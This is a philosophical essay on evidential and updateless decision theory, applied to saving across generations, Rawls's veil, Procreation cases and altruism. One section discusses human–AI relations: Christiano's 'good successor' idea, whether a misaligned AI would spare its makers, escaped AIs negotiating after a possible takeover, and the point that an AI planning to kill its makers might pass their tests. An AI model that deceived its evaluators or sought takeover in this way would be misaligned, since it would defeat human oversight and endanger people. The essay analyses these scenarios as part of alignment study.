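Replacing the parties with trustees, who choose on other people's behalf, doesn't help either. If a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and her choice can't affect whom she represents, she can work out that her client is in the first generation. The problem remains even if nobody can say exactly when the first generation lived, because the society still had a beginning, and a theory of justice should cover a society that had one.

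### Choosing a principle as evidence

Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is to drop the assumption that the parties' choice causes anything. On their *evidential view*, a party's agreement to a principle gives her evidence that the principle governs her society, but doesn't cause it to. The parties must also follow evidential decision theory, because under causal decision theory they would have no reason to prefer one principle to another when their choice has no effects.

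Here a party's choice doesn't bring the second generation into existence, so she can no longer use that to argue that she must be in the first. She also can't rule out being in the second generation on the grounds that her choice is evidence about whether that generation exists but not about whether she does. That would be the same fallacy as concluding that the masked man isn't my father because I know who my father is and don't know who the masked man is.

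If she chooses to save nothing, she learns that she is in the first generation and lives at level 5. If she chooses to save, she learns that there are two generations and she could be in either. If the generations are equally large, her expected level is then (1 + 13) / 2 = 7, so she would rather learn that she will choose to save.

The evidential view also explains English's repair. The parties can't affect what their ancestors saved, but under full compliance their choice is excellent evidence about it, and the dominance argument leaves out this evidence. They have no reason to favour the exact history that led to their births, because they are already certain that they exist. Even an assembly of all generations becomes possible, since its members would learn how many people ever live rather than decide it.

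Mogensen argues that Rawls needed evidential decision theory all along, in reply to the possible objection that it is itself an ad hoc addition. Rawls doesn't say what happens if the parties disagree, because they are all in the same situation and will choose alike. Suppose two parties get 10 each if both choose principle P, 8 each if both choose Q, and nothing if they differ. An evidential party expects the other to match her and chooses P. A causal party who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will choose P values P at 4 and Q at 4.8, so she chooses Q. If disagreement were worth 7 to each of them, she would value P at 8.2 and Q at 7.6, so she would choose P. She can't ignore the payoff from disagreement unless she makes a further assumption, such as that the other party is equally likely to choose either principle.

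Mogensen also argues from the timing of the choice. Rawls's principles mainly govern the circumstances people are born into. Parties who could cause those circumstances would have to choose before they were born, whereas parties who treat their choice as evidence can be ordinary people who have temporarily set aside what they know about themselves. This is a good reason to prefer the evidential view within Rawls's theory, where full compliance guarantees the link between generations, but it doesn't show that real choices are evidence about the past.

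### From the veil to average welfare

The parties still have to decide how much to save. Rawls favoured making the worst-off group as well off as possible, but he didn't apply this rule to saving. The first generation is the worst off and saving can't benefit it, so the rule would require no saving. Gustafsson and Mogensen assume instead that the parties maximise expected welfare. That requires each party to assign a probability to being in a generation that may never exist.

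In their Case Two, the first generation gets 5 if it saves nothing. If it saves, it gets 1, and a fair coin toss determines whether there will be a second generation, which would get 13. There are at least three ways to value saving.

| Rule | How a party thinks of her chances | Value of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | She is equally likely to be in either generation, and judges each by how it fares if it exists | (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 |
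| Veiled average | She is equally likely to be in any of the three possible positions | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 = 5 |
| Ex post average | The coin is fair, and she is equally likely to be anyone who exists once it has landed | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 |

So saving is better than, as good as or worse than consuming everything, depending on the rule. The last two rules correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a coin, wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is one third, which matches the veiled average. Others say one half, which matches the ex post average.

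Gustafsson and Mogensen choose between the rules by looking at sequences of decisions. Under their version of the *Pareto* principle, society should not follow a plan if another available plan leads to the same people existing and makes all of them better off however chance turns out.

The conditional average violates this principle. In Case Three, a first generation can play it safe or take a risk before a fair coin lands. If it takes the risk and the coin lands heads, it decides whether to have descendants.

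| Plan | Heads | Tails | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | First generation 2 | First generation 10 | 6 |
| Take the risk, then have descendants | First generation 7, second 1 | First generation 11 | 5 |
| Take the risk, then have none | First generation 3 | First generation 11 | 7 |

Once the coin has landed heads, having descendants gives an average of (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 and having none gives 3, so the rule favours having descendants. The first generation foresees this, so it values taking the risk at 5 and chooses the safe option. But taking the risk and then having no descendants would have left it one unit better off whether the coin landed heads or tails. In a similar case, the veiled average leaves a generation with 1 or 17 when it could have had 2 or 18.

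The ex post average never does this. It gives each outcome a fixed value, the average welfare of the people in it, and maximises the expected value. If the same people exist and all of them are better off, the average is higher. A society that follows this rule has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would choose the principle with the highest expected average welfare, a form of average utilitarianism.

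### How good is the argument for the average?

The sequential argument depends on society deciding again after the coin lands. If the parties could choose a whole plan and count on society to keep to it, the conditional average would select the last plan in the table, which scores 7. The veiled average would also select the better plan in its own problem case, by 10 to 9. When comparing whole plans, neither rule prefers one that is worse for the same people on every toss. Gustafsson (2019), in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, defends looking at sequences because people have to apply principles of justice repeatedly as society changes. But a principle could tell each generation to continue the plan that was best at the start, and under full compliance each generation would. Updateless parties would find this natural, so they need a different reason to prefer the ex post average.

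Gustafsson and Mogensen also object that the veiled average can favour an option that gives every generation, if it exists, lower expected welfare than the alternative. Their own rule, the ex post average, can do the same. In Case Six, one option gives the first generation 6 and the second 2. The other gives the first generation 5 on average and the second, if it exists, 1. The latter still has the higher ex post average, 5 against 4, because the second generation exists only when the first does badly, so nobody lives at 1 in the good outcome.

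They reply that a party needn't mind, since she is more likely to be in the first generation under that option. A defender of the veiled average can give the same reply to the case against it. The remaining dispute is about probabilities. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that evidential reasoners who accept the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty can be led into bets that are certain to lose, but they concede that this argument doesn't apply directly when the two generations consist of different people.

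The rule can also favor an option that is worse for everyone affected. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) compares two options whose results depend on a fair coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

Ann's prospects are the same either way. Bob has an even chance of getting 1 under both options. Otherwise he gets 7 under A and 9 under B, so B is better for him. The rule selects A. A selfish party behind the veil would too, because she is certain to be Bob if the coin lands tails but may be Ann if it lands heads. Her interests therefore differ from those of the people she might turn out to be. Gustafsson and Mogensen say that moral objections to average utilitarianism don't sway the parties, who care only about themselves, but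 accept that such objections may count against the whole approach. Bob's case is a strong objection of this kind, because the veil is supposed to produce principles that people could accept for themselves.

Rawls might also have disliked how much the result could require of early generations. When the number of people is fixed, maximizing the average also maximizes the total. So if saving now would make many later people much richer, maximizing the ex post average would require early generations to save as much as under the utilitarian models he wanted to avoid.

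### Schwarz's Procreation case

The parties behind the evidential veil know that they exist, but a functional agent may also consider how its way of deciding affected whether it was born. Schwarz objects to FDT on this ground in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather have a miserable life than none. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born, so under FDT he should have a child. A causal decision theorist in his place stays childless and has a much better life.

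The answer depends on how strong the link with his father is. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0. If FDT's advice against children would have left him only a 10 percent chance of existing, that advice is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so he should have the child. If it would have left him a 50 percent chance, it is worth 5, and he should not. The calculation also needs a value for never existing, which Gustafsson and Mogensen doubt anyone can give.

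The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* explored the same idea in 2011. In its story, a god called Prometheus creates only people he expects to take one box of $100 when they could take two. The post then puts evolution in Prometheus's place and asks whether people should have as many children as possible, since they descend from those who did. A commenter, Aris Katsaris, changed the choice to one between mutilating oneself and taking a million dollars, with Prometheus creating only those he expects to choose mutilation. Katsaris would take the money because he already knows he exists.

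Defenders of FDT reply that Schwarz's comparison is unfair. Heighn, in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, points out that the functional agent has a father who decides as he does, while the causal agent has a father who decides differently. Heighn proposes a version in which everyone's father used the same decision theory as his child. In that version, functional agents are miserable and most causal agents are never born. But anyone choosing whether to have a child has already been born, and would be happier without one. Whether the unborn count against causal decision theory depends on whether the person choosing cares about possibilities in which he doesn't exist. Similarly, someone asked to pay in the counterfactual mugging has to decide whether she cares about a world she knows is not hers.

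Another reply concerns the father's own reason for having a child. His choice could help explain his own birth only if the grandfather had faced the same choice, and so on through earlier generations. If the chain has a beginning, the first man in it had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. This keeps the case coherent, but any doubt about whether the two choices match weakens the son's reason to have a child.

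An ordinary evidential agent would not have the child, because he already knows he exists and his choice gives him no further evidence of it. The case is therefore no problem for the evidential veil. It is a problem for agents who reason so updatelessly that they ignore even the fact that they are alive.

### Generations that know when they live

Suppose each generation inherits a sealed vault and, before opening it, must decide whether to fill another for its successors. A generation loses 10 by filling a vault and gains 50 if the one it inherits is full. A selfish generation that follows evidential decision theory should fill the next vault if its doing so is evidence that raises the probability of its own being full by more than 20 percentage points. Once it has looked inside its own vault, it no longer has this reason, just as evidential players on the donation ladder lose theirs when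 they learn their positions. Real people are in a similar position, since they know roughly when they were born and what earlier generations left them.

We already know most of what earlier generations saved for us. Rawls's remark that nothing we do now can affect what they saved is therefore a good argument even for evidential agents, though it fails behind the veil of ignorance. An updateless generation would still save for the next one, whatever it had inherited, even if it were the first generation, with no predecessors to inherit from, like player 1 on the ladder.

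Even a generation that didn't know what its ancestors had chosen would have to estimate how closely its own choice matched theirs. Rawls's parties can assume a perfect match. But people in 1700 had different beliefs, technology and institutions, and few of them thought about saving in this way, so our decisions may be weak evidence about theirs.

The veil also has a different purpose from updateless choice. Rawls makes the parties selfish and ignorant to find fair principles, and Mogensen stresses that anyone can take up their standpoint at any time by reasoning as they would. A woman alive today can work out in this way that justice requires her generation to save. That doesn't give her a selfish reason to save, since she knows when she lives and that later generations can't repay her. Updateless choice gives her a selfish reason only if, like the unhurt hiker, she uses a prior on which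 she could have been in the others' place, and still cares how she would have fared there. Otherwise she has only moral reasons to save.

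## What does it imply between humans and AI systems?

The next inheritors of the world might be AI systems instead of people. Humans decide which systems to build, but a powerful enough system could then decide what happens to humans. Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it tries to do what its makers want. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, often heard colleagues say that no unaligned AI could be a good successor to humanity, and he argued against them in a 2018 essay, *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*

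Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. A good successor is only his Plan B, because he would much prefer to build an aligned AI, which would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible. He argues for the plan partly from the golden rule, since he wants to help people who cannot repay him and thinks the same may apply to aliens. He also argues for it from a civilisation's own interests.

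### Trading places with a simulated civilisation

Christiano imagines a civilisation that simulates a planet like its own and restarts the simulation until intelligent life evolves. When the inhabitants are slightly less advanced than their hosts, the hosts show them the real world and hand it over. The newcomers would be safer there than the hosts were, because they run on computers. Ecological collapse would not threaten them directly, and they could think as fast as any AI they built. Christiano admitted in 2018 that this was a hopelessly impractical way to make an AI, and it is still impossible to run such a simulation.

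If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, while civilisations just like it would emerge from simulations elsewhere and take over other worlds. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent chance of extinction. But a civilisation that refuses to take part can keep its own world and gain another. Suppose half of all civilisations are helpers, who are willing to hand over their worlds, and half are keepers, who accept the risk of extinction instead. If handovers always work, a civilisation of each type can expect to control the following number of worlds.

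| What the helpers do | Each helper | Each keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their own worlds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hand over to anyone | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Hand over only to other helpers | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If hosts hand over their worlds unconditionally, worlds move from civilisations that help to civilisations that would keep theirs. Christiano therefore proposes that the hosts test the simulated people and release them only if those people would have handed over their own world in the hosts' position. The average is 0.95 worlds per civilisation with or without this condition, so it changes only which civilisations get them.

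A commenter under the essay pointed out that the test has to require more than generosity. A "CooperateBot", which gives control to whoever comes along, would hand over its world. But releasing it amounts to giving your world to a random civilisation, because it will hand your world to whoever comes along next. The hosts should release only people who would apply this same rule when deciding whom to release, so the condition refers to itself.

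Christiano thinks the scheme makes sense to an updateless agent, and that even a causal decision theorist might accept it. A civilisation deciding whether to help simulated people can't easily rule out that it is also simulated and that its hosts are watching. If they are, its willingness to hand over its world would cause its release. Suppose it gives even odds to being in this situation and expects to get nothing if it fails the test. Being a helper is then worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 worlds to it, and being a keeper is worth ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. It should become a keeper if it puts the chance that it is simulated below about 47 percent.

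### Can one civilisation tell what another would do?

This scheme is more like acausal trade than ECL because it requires checking. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that agents who trade acausally usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, whereas agents in ECL don't.

The commenter who raised the CooperateBot problem described the handovers as a graph. Each civilisation is a point, and arrows labelled with probabilities lead from it to the civilisations that might receive its world. Other arrows lead to final states, where control stops moving because a civilisation has died out, aligned an AI or escaped the danger some other way. This is a Markov chain, similar to the one Google's PageRank used to rank web pages. Each civilisation knows little about the others, but has to decide where to send control so that control will probably end up somewhere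 good.

A group of civilisations could try passing control mostly to one another. This works only if members are easy to recognise and enough of them have some chance of aligning an AI. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of aligning an AI, a 10 percent chance of dying out and a 60 percent chance of handing over control. If members hand over only to one another, the probability that control eventually reaches an aligned AI is 0.3 / (1 − 0.6), or 75 percent. If half the handovers go to outsiders who never succeed, the probability falls to 0.3 / (1 − 0.3), or about 43 percent. The commenter doubted that forming such a group was the best strategy.

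Christiano and the commenter disagreed about whether anyone could make the necessary predictions. The commenter hoped for help from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. But the useful evidence it provides grows at best with the logarithm of the size of the thing it predicts, which is very little for a whole civilisation. Christiano thought nothing so elaborate was necessary, because the hosts could run the simulation, watch what the inhabitants did, and release them with a probability equal to the chance that they would follow the same scheme.

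The commenter replied that a perfectly simulated civilisation must use less computing power than its hosts, and any civilisation it simulates must use less still, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. To avoid this, the hosts would have to guess what aliens would do in a situation the hosts couldn't fully simulate, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano suggested faking the results, since simulating a person who *believes* she has seen the output of an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating a brain. He thought one might predict what modern humanity would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people, and that some of the aliens could help to explain the others.

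This deals better with the resources the test needs than with its accuracy. Suppose the test passes every helper but also some keepers. If half of all civilisations are helpers, helping leaves a civilisation better off than keeping its world only if the test passes fewer than 11 percent of keepers. If one in ten is a helper, the limit is about 1.2 percent, and the hosts also need about ten simulations to find one helper. Anyone who suspects a test has a reason to look generous, and Christiano concedes that the argument depends on whether people can look nice and later defect.

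### What would an AI gain by sparing its makers?

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, rejected a more hopeful version of this reasoning in a 2022 post, *Decision Theory Does Not Imply That We Get to Have Nice Things*. Some people had suggested that a misaligned AI with a good decision theory would cooperate with humanity by leaving it a few stars. Soares replied that such an AI would cooperate only when doing so served its goals. For example, he argued that an AI that wants only paperclips would turn people into paperclips if they built it by accident and had nothing to offer it.

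An AI can't exist unless someone builds it, just as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker can't reach the city unless someone drives him. People might therefore have something to offer an AI in return for being spared. Suppose an AI would go on to control a billion star systems, and its makers want to keep one. If being disposed to let them keep one raises the AI's chance of existing by *d*, then doing so is the better policy for the AI whenever *d* is above one in a billion. Even makers who are very poor at predicting whether an AI would spare them could therefore give it enough reason to do so.

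But *d* may well be zero. It is zero if the makers would have built the AI regardless of what they expected it to do, or if an AI that plans to kill them can pass all their tests. The argument also requires the AI to keep to its policy after it has taken control, whereas an ordinary evidential agent would notice that it already exists and stop helping them.

Humans have a stronger position before the outcome is certain. Forethought's *Project Ideas* considers a period in which misaligned AIs have escaped and could plausibly take over, but humans could still prevent it. Suppose the AIs have a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything worth having. Fighting would then give the AIs an expected 48 percent of the original total and humans 32 percent, so both sides would do better with any settlement that gives the AIs between 48 and 68 percent. As in Gauthier's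 theory, humans' power to do harm protects them here, but only while they have it. Each side must also trust the other to keep the settlement.

### Could someone else pay?

On the donation ladder, a player can have reason to help someone who will never be able to help her. Finnveden thinks an AI that accepts ECL might similarly give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. For this to happen, some distant agents would have to care about civilisations like ours and prefer saving one to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. That preference is a demanding condition, because a distant utilitarian might be glad that humans survive but prefer that the AI fill the solar system with a much larger number of happy minds.

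The most likely benefactors are humans elsewhere who did align their AI. Suppose one human civilisation in ten succeeds, gains a billion star systems, and devotes 1 percent of them to the goals of AIs that spared their makers. The AIs of the other nine civilisations would then share 10 million systems, each having given up one. People could promise this now, before they know whether they will succeed, but those who succeed would have to keep the promise afterwards.

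They would also have to know whom to reward, and from a distance it may be very hard to tell the civilisations that really fell from others that merely sound plausible. Doing so might require simulating a good part of the history of the universe. If the nine real civilisations are among a trillion candidates, each AI can expect a hundred-thousandth of a star system in return for the one it gave up. The AI also has to predict who would reward it and what they would accept as sparing humanity.

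An AI could also spare humans because it likes them slightly. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter compares this to humans meeting a weaker alien species they have no reason to kill. The aliens can communicate, and their wishes are about as coherent as ours. If the humans care even a little about being nice, the aliens may hope to be left alone. This reason for hope depends on the AI's values, so it still applies even if Soares is right about decision theory.

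### Do humans and AI systems choose alike?

ECL gives people a reason to benefit distant AIs only if human decisions are evidence about what those AIs will do. Finnveden thinks human decisions are less likely to correlate with those of AIs than with those of evolved aliens, because an AI's mind probably differs more from a human mind than an alien's does, and an AI will probably face different kinds of decisions. DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL focus on humans and early AIs, but he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too.

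Even a weak correlation would matter a lot, because AIs may control much of what happens in the universe. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create AI more intelligent than themselves, since evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. Some of these AIs will share their makers' values, so helping them is the same as helping evolved aliens. Finnveden's question about AI concerns the rest, whose values are very different from what their makers intended.

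There is a little evidence about how language models reason in such cases. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) studies models that cannot communicate with one another, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as its main example. A commenter agreed that the results showed a tendency towards superrational reasoning, but argued that cooperation between different models would require further, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that cooperates because it assumes others think as it does can be exploited by models that defect, so a superrational tendency is useful to a model only if it can tell which others share it. The commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 could be exploited in this way.

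GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may be better at predicting one another. That would be evidence about cooperation among AIs, for example between two systems that are supposed to monitor each other, but not evidence that their choices correlate with those of humans, who know and want different things. A model's answer to a puzzle is also weak evidence of what a far more powerful AI would do with a planet, especially if that AI had revised its own decision theory.

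### What should people do differently?

Finnveden's uncertainty leaves room for giving some weight to the goals of misaligned AIs. An AI takeover would then be slightly less bad than it seemed, since the AI would get what many distant cooperators want. But Finnveden would be surprised if ECL told us to count a random AI's values more than half as much as our own. Only AIs that care about the whole universe and accept ECL would count at all, and he doubts that AIs will do so by default. If 40 percent of misaligned AIs met those conditions and their values counted half as much as ours, a takeover would still be 80 percent as bad as we had thought.

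He therefore doesn't think ECL makes alignment work much less valuable. Christiano reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In 2018 he guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing by their own standards would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, though he thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90 percent.

ECL also makes human extinction from other causes look slightly less bad, because aliens would eventually settle some of the space that humans left empty. Finnveden once estimated that aliens would never settle about a third of the space humans could reach first. He puts the chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth at perhaps another third, so only about a tenth of the space would stay empty. Even if alien values counted as much as ours, preventing extinction would keep about a tenth of its value for someone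 who cares equally about each additional region of space. Finnveden expects the reduction to be less than half, since he doesn't think alien values should count that much. Because the case for preventing a takeover also weakens, the relative priority of the two goals changes less than the case for either one.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden sees more promise in making AIs easier to cooperate with in case they turn out misaligned. He suggests trying not to make them spiteful or unwilling to compromise. An AI that gains less and less from each additional star would also have more reason to trade. He estimates that ECL makes work on how misaligned AIs treat alien civilisations between 1.5 and 10 times as valuable. The range partly reflects his view that people should care somewhat about aliens anyway.

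People may also make promises to early AI systems, for instance to reward them for cooperating. A commenter on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks whether ECL gives us a reason to keep such promises. Breaking our promises would be evidence that other civilisations in our position break theirs. But this is bad for us only if keeping promises makes early AIs elsewhere more willing to trade, which the commenter doubts. There may be a better reason to treat early AIs well. Somewhere, the agents in power may have values unlike ours while the AIs they are building share ours. If we are considerate towards AIs that want different things from us, those agents may be more likely to be considerate towards AIs that want what we want. As the commenter notes, this reason doesn't depend on how our own AIs behave.

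Trying to please distant misaligned AIs is much harder. In principle, people could design AI so that, if it ended up misaligned, it would at least pursue goals that those distant AIs approve of. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm. He also worries about AIs that take up these questions too early. An AI might rush to commit before others do, hoping for a better deal, and if several did so, they could all end up worse off. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about such topics until they, and we, are more competent.

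## Is helping on policy grounds the same as altruism?

An AI might spare its makers because it likes them a little, or because sparing them is part of its best policy. The makers survive either way, but the two reasons can lead to different actions when circumstances change.

Suppose Maya and Nora each play a game with a stranger. In each game, both players can pay $10 to send the other $30. Maya values a dollar for her partner as much as 50 cents for herself, and she thinks she can't infer anything about his choice from her own. Nora doesn't care what her partner gets, but she is sure he will make the same choice she does.

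| | Maya's gain from paying | Nora's gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.5 × $30 − $10 = $5 | $30 − $10 = $20 |
| A coin toss makes the partner's choice | $5 | −$10 |
| Each $10 sends only $15 | 0.5 × $15 − $10 = −$2.50 | $15 − $10 = $5 |

Both women pay in the original game. If a coin flip determines the partner's choice, only Maya pays. If the help is worth less, only Nora pays. Even when they both pay, they want different things. If the stranger finds $30 in the street the next day, Maya is pleased for him and Nora is indifferent.

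### Care and cooperation

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, draws a similar distinction between two kinds of morality. *Care-morality* is concern for other people's welfare as you define it. *Cooperation-morality* is concern for their ability to achieve their goals as they define them, and it includes honesty and fairness. If you have borrowed a friend's boots and he is planning a reckless climb, care might lead you to hide them, while cooperation would lead you to give them back.

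Ngo thinks care mainly suits agents much less capable than you, such as infants, animals and future people. You don't have to think much about their plans or what they think of you, and you may even get to choose what they will want. Cooperation suits agents about as capable as you. If you offer your equals nothing but care, you may well end up fighting them, because they can disagree with you about what is good for them and can't be sure of your motives. But cooperation is a poor guide to creating new people, because someone who only wanted them to achieve their goals could make sure they wanted nothing difficult.

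Superrational cooperation is cooperation in Ngo's sense, since it promotes the beneficiary's values even if the helper sees no point in them. But the parties can be unequal in power. A strong civilisation can have reason to spare a weak one that reasons the same way, even if it doesn't care what happens to the weak one.

Policy-level reasoning might also lead to something like care. If a selfish agent chose a policy without knowing whether it would turn out to be a person or a hen, it would want people to treat hens well. Ngo finds it tempting to derive care this way, but for now he treats the idea only as a direction to explore. He doesn't know what it would mean to make a commitment before having any values, or how updateless choice by one agent relates to a veil of ignorance that covers many agents.

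### Counting the golden rule twice

Christiano's case for handing the world to a simulated alien civilisation rested partly on the golden rule and partly on updateless reasoning. Wei Dai asked him whether he saw the golden rule as one of his values or as a policy. If Christiano already valued the aliens' welfare, and updateless reasoning gave him another reason to help them, he might be counting the same intuition twice and end up too nice, or too certain that he ought to be nice.

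Suppose someone finds the golden rule compelling and therefore values a dollar for an alien at 40 cents. She then works out that for every dollar she gives to aliens, she can expect similar agents to provide 40 cents' worth of help for her own goals. If these are separate reasons, they roughly add up, and she should be willing to give up as much as 80 cents to provide a dollar. But if she valued the aliens at 40 cents only because she had already vaguely understood the policy argument, she should give up no more than 40 cents.

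Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition he had before making any detailed judgments about values or decision theory, and before separating the two, a distinction he finds very murky. If he learned that decision theory captured the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about his values, and vice versa. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting.

Evidence for one explanation usually weakens when a second explanation turns up. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she values aliens' welfare for its own sake. She believes that nine in ten people who do so find the golden rule compelling, compared with one in ten of everyone else. She finds it compelling herself, which raises the probability to 90 percent. If she then learns that policy-level reasoning makes the rule compelling to six in ten people who don't value aliens' welfare for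 its own sake, the probability falls to 60 percent.

Another version of the worry is that natural selection may have made people kind because kindness was a good policy for their ancestors, so adding policy reasons to kindness would count the same benefits twice. But people also make larger sacrifices for animals and future generations than selfish policy reasoning would justify, unless that reasoning were extremely updateless. In a discussion of this argument, a commenter pointed out that taste evolved largely to guide us to healthy food, yet taste and health are still separate reasons to eat kale. This is a good reply for someone who knows what she values, but it doesn't help someone who is using the golden rule to work out her values.

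Such a person could consider a case in which policy gives her no reason to help. Suppose a hen is suffering, no other cooperator cares about hens, nobody similar to the person faces a similar choice, and the person is sure she could never have been a hen. If she still wants to help as much as before, she values the hen's welfare, and any policy reasons she has in other cases are additional. If her concern fades, it probably came from the policy argument, and she shouldn't count that argument again. The test is hard to carry out because people form their intuitions in a world where these conditions rarely hold, and imagining that they hold may not change how anyone feels.

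Christiano suspects that part of the question is only about words. Someone who helps agents with different values could describe herself either as updateless about her own values or as having her own values and exerting acausal influence on agents who don't share them.

### Why an altruist should not update

Christiano has a separate argument that altruists should choose updatelessly. A woman thinks a mathematical statement has a 50 percent chance of being true. Her calculator, which is right 99 percent of the time, then outputs "true." Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. The bet looks terrible, since she should be only 99 percent confident.

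But suppose the universe is so large that *N* copies of her face the same situation, each with her own calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. Every copy whose calculator said "true" will decide as she does. There are 0.99*N* of these if the statement is true and 0.01*N* if it is false. If she is an evidential agent who updates on what her calculator told her, the bet is worth

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = $0.88*N*

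so she accepts. She would even risk $9,800 to win $1. If she uses her prior instead, the bet is worth

0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ −$4.50*N*

and she refuses any bet that risks more than $99 to win $1, which is what the calculator's reliability justifies.

Christiano argues that the agent who updates counts the calculator's answer twice, once to form her belief and again to work out how many copies would be betting. An evidential agent who cares about all her copies can't avoid the second use, so Christiano concludes that she should stop using the answer to form her belief and judge her options by her prior.

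A selfish agent doesn't make this mistake. She counts only her own winnings, so after updating she values the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and refuses. Christiano therefore thinks altruists should be updateless, but he is unsure whether selfish agents should be, for example in Transparent Newcomb.

The argument also works only if the number of copies who bet depends on whether the statement is true. One commenter imagined that the copies whose calculators said "false" would bet against the statement whenever she bet on it. All *N* copies would then bet whether or not the statement was true, they would lose an average of $9.01 each, and updating would do no harm.

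Another commenter thought that training could produce the same error in AI systems. Suppose many copies of a learning algorithm receive rewards based on their total winnings, and in each round either all the copies that saw "true" or all that saw "false" can bet. When the bet wins, more copies have just taken it than when it loses, so the copies will learn to take it even though it loses them money on average.

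For agents who are not impartial, Christiano treats updatelessness as a matter of what they care about. He imagines someone splitting into two copies, A and B, each with a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. If a copy doesn't know which one she is, she expects to gain ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = 50 cents from a policy of pressing. Once A learns that she is A, she has a reason to press only if she cares about B. So being updateless here amounts to caring about a copy of yourself who has seen something different.

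Christiano adds that any two agents could benefit from committing to value each other's welfare. Copies are especially well placed to do this because they start out the same and can easily see what terms would be fair. A selfish agent might therefore make itself altruistic as a matter of policy. It would then really care, as Maya does, but it would have changed itself for reasons like Nora's.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

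The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull use the name *Homo moralis* for someone who acts partly as if everyone did the same. She gives a weight of 1 − κ to her payoff given what others do, and a weight of κ to what her payoff would be if they all acted as she does. She is selfish if κ is 0 and follows a version of Kant's rule if κ is 1. An altruist instead maximises her own payoff plus α times the other player's.

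Homo moralis gives no direct weight to anyone else's payoff, but Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves a result he sums up as "ex ante Homo Moralis is altruistic". He considers two-player games in which the roles may differ, so "doing the same" has no obvious meaning. To give it one, he has each player choose a plan for both roles before a coin toss assigns them.

In the case of the two hikers, the unhurt one can spend $10 worth of effort to spare the other a $100 loss. Homo moralis plans to help if κ × $100 is more than $10, because if the other hiker acted as she does, her plan would protect her whenever she was the one hurt. An altruist who already knows he is unhurt helps if α × $100 is more than $10. Both need a weight above 0.1, even though she cares only about herself and he doesn't consider that he could have been the one hurt.

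Laslier's proof applies to any *equilibrium* in which both players have the same plan, meaning that neither would gain by being the only one to change it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the acts planned for roles 1 and 2, with an asterisk for the equilibrium plan, and let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs in each role. If a player changes only her act in role 1, Homo moralis values the new plan at

½ u₁(a₁, a₂\*) + ½(1 − κ) u₂(a₁\*, a₂\*) + ½κ u₂(a₁, a₂\*)

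The middle term doesn't depend on a₁, so she can ignore it. Doubling the rest gives

u₁(a₁, a₂\*) + κ u₂(a₁, a₂\*)

which is exactly what an altruist with α = κ maximises in role 1. The same holds for role 2, so every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium among altruists. The payoff in role 2 affects how she acts in role 1 because she imagines being in role 2 herself and facing someone who acts as she does.

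The reverse isn't true, as a prisoner's dilemma shows. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, she gets 2.5 and the other gets 0.

| | Altruists | Homo moralis |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium if | α is at least 1/4 | κ is at least 1/3 |
| Defection is an equilibrium if | α is at most 2/3 | κ is at most 1/2 |

Suppose the weight is 0.3 and the other player cooperates. An altruist values cooperating at 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 and defecting at 2.5, so she cooperates. Homo moralis values cooperating in both roles at 2, defecting in only one role at 1.95, and defecting in both at 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.05, so she defects in both.

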